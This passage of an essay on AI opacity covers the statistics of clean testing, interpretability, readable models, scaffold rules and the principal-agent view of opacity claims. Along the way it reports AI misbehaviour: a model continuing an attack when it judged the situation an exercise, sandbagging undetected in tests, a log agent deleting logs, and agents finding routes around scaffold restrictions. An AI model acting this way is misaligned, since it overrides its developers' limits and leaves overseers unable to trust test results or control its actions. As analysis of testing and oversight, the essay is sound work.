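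A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coin tosses fit this description too. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a large number will come up heads. But if someone secretly turned the first ten coins to heads, the later tosses would not make up for it, whereas Kasparov would adjust his play if someone took one of his pawns, and would probably still beat most people. We can therefore predict the result of a capable system's actions even in circumstances that nobody has tried.

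This helps a developer only if she knows what the system is aiming for. Anyone who expected the CoinRun agents to reach the coin would have been wrong once the coin moved. The developer may also care more about the steps than the result. The log agent's developer could be confident that it would get the disk below 90% full and have no idea that it would delete the logs. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach a desirable outcome and that most of them have bad side effects.

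Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. The argument also concerns prediction rather than explanation, and a weaker player often understands a strong move after seeing how the game continued. Superior ability can't account for most of the opacity described so far, since the two-weight robot was not cleverer than its developer.

### What clean tests can show

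A developer who can't predict an agent from its internal workings can test it many times, but there is a limit to what she can learn this way. Suppose she runs 10,000 independent tests and the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. In general, *n* clean tests give a limit of about 3/*n*.

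If people use the agent 100 million times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but she can't establish that from her tests. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, she would need about 300 million tests without a failure, and she would have to start again if she retrained the agent.

This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The table shows how the limit changes in other situations, each with 10,000 clean tests and 100 million uses.

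| Situation | Failures the tests can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The tests resemble real use | 30,000 |
| 1% of uses are of a kind missing from the tests | Just over 1 million |
| The model recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those | 300,000 |
| The model recognises every test and never fails in one | 100 million |
| Only a known 1% of uses can go wrong, and all the tests cover those | 300 |

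In the second row, the agent might fail every time it meets one of the untested situations. The cleaning robot's developer had this problem after her 500 simulated evenings. In the third row, only the 1,000 tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests give any information about how it behaves in real use.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for current models. In Anthropic's reruns, the internal research model was much more likely to continue its attack when it treated the situation as an exercise. Another model might behave better when it treats a situation as a test. GPT-6 Astra can underperform in tests without being detected when pushed to do so. Barez and colleagues warn that neither training models to behave well nor trying to provoke failures reliably protects against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

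If a developer knows that only certain situations can cause a failure, she can concentrate her tests on those and learn a hundred times more from the same number of tests, as the last row of the table shows. But she can't get this knowledge by running more random tests. She has to learn something about how the agent works, or restrict what it can do. The arithmetic therefore permanently limits what developers can learn from testing alone, which is a good reason to combine it with interpretability research.

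### Whether people are any easier to explain

Nobody can trace a judge's or a doctor's decision through the neurons in their brain, yet we let them make important decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. The shoppers who didn't realise that position had influenced their choice of stockings are an example of human opacity. Zerilli and colleagues think we should explain algorithmic decisions as we usually explain human ones, by giving reasons rather than describing the machinery.

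This standard is reasonable for someone refused a loan, who mainly wants a justification, but a developer who has to repair the system needs to know the cause.

People also have more experience with other people than with neural networks. Someone who passes a driving test on dry roads will probably slow down in snow, and an examiner can rely on this because human drivers have a lot in common. A network that passes the same test might have learned to recognise the road by something that snow covers up. A faulty network can also cause more accidents than a bad driver, because a company may install it in a million cars.

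AI systems are in some ways easier to study than people. A developer can record every activation, remove a unit, or rerun an agent with one fact changed, and nobody can do this with a person. So even if people and AI systems are equally opaque today, developers have better means of making progress in explaining AI decisions.

### Choosing models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that developers often don't need an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are often unreliable, and that a readable model can often be as accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool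 that US courts have used.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). They acknowledge a well-documented trade-off between performance and explainability, but write that the performance lost by choosing a more explainable model varies and may often be small. They also point out that accuracy on data similar to the training data is not always the best measure of a good decision.

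Rudin's argument is strongest when the inputs are a small number of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or income. It doesn't yet extend to agents that write software or search the web, because nobody has written a readable set of rules that does these jobs nearly as well as a language model. R5's designers could write a plan with six drives because its task was simple. A readable type of model can also become unreadable as it grows, and few people could follow a decision tree with a million branches.

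Some researchers are trying to make language models themselves easier to read. Barez and colleagues include weight-sparse training among the methods for designing interpretable networks. This method forces most of the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and the researchers found a circuit for this that was small enough for a person to follow. But their models were small and needed much more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. A company that wanted to build its most capable agent this way would have to find a method that needs much less computation or accept a less capable agent.

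Developers also have an easier option, which is to keep the opaque model and put readable rules around it. Suppose the log agent's scaffold refuses every command to delete a file unless a person has approved that deletion. The developer still can't say why the model tries to delete the logs, but she can say that it won't delete them through the scaffold without approval. The rule protects the logs only if the agent has no other way to delete files, and the agents in the 2026 incidents repeatedly found routes that their developers had overlooked.

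### Who benefits from claims of opacity

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that we shouldn't accept claims of technical opacity at face value, because the people making them may benefit from being believed. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when someone who is supposed to act for another person has their own interests and knows more about what they are doing. (The "agent" here is a person or an organisation, not an AI system.) Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public bodies that make decisions with algorithms as agents of the public, at least in some contexts. Their argument has three main steps:

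1. Whoever builds a decision-making system chooses the algorithm, and so controls how opaque the system is.
2. An opaque system makes it harder for the public to notice errors, bias or carelessness.
3. The builders therefore have a reason to choose opaque systems, or to exaggerate how little anyone can know about them.

Their main concern is deliberate secrecy, which organisations often justify by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people cheat the system. They also think technical opacity can serve as an excuse. Even if nobody can follow a network's calculations, its builders can disclose its objective, its training data and how often it makes mistakes.

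They propose using patterns of errors as a warning sign. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. An auditor can calculate these rates from the system's decisions and reliable information about who was qualified, without looking at any weights. Under their proposal, a difference this large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut. They mention a job-application screening tool that Amazon built and later abandoned because it disadvantaged women.

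A company's interest in claiming opacity doesn't make the claim false. University researchers with no product to defend have also struggled to explain very small networks, even with complete access. Companies may also have the opposite incentive, since customers and regulators would be more willing to trust a system its developers appeared to understand. The disclosures that Cofone and Strandburg recommend would help the public judge a system as a whole, but they wouldn't necessarily explain why an agent took a particular action.

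Their argument is most useful for separating what developers can't find out from what they have chosen not to investigate or reveal. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face involved both. Nobody knows how to read an agent's motives reliably from its activations. But the investigators also couldn't rerun the agents or examine their training, because of decisions OpenAI had made. Whatever the reasons for those decisions, different ones would have removed both obstacles.
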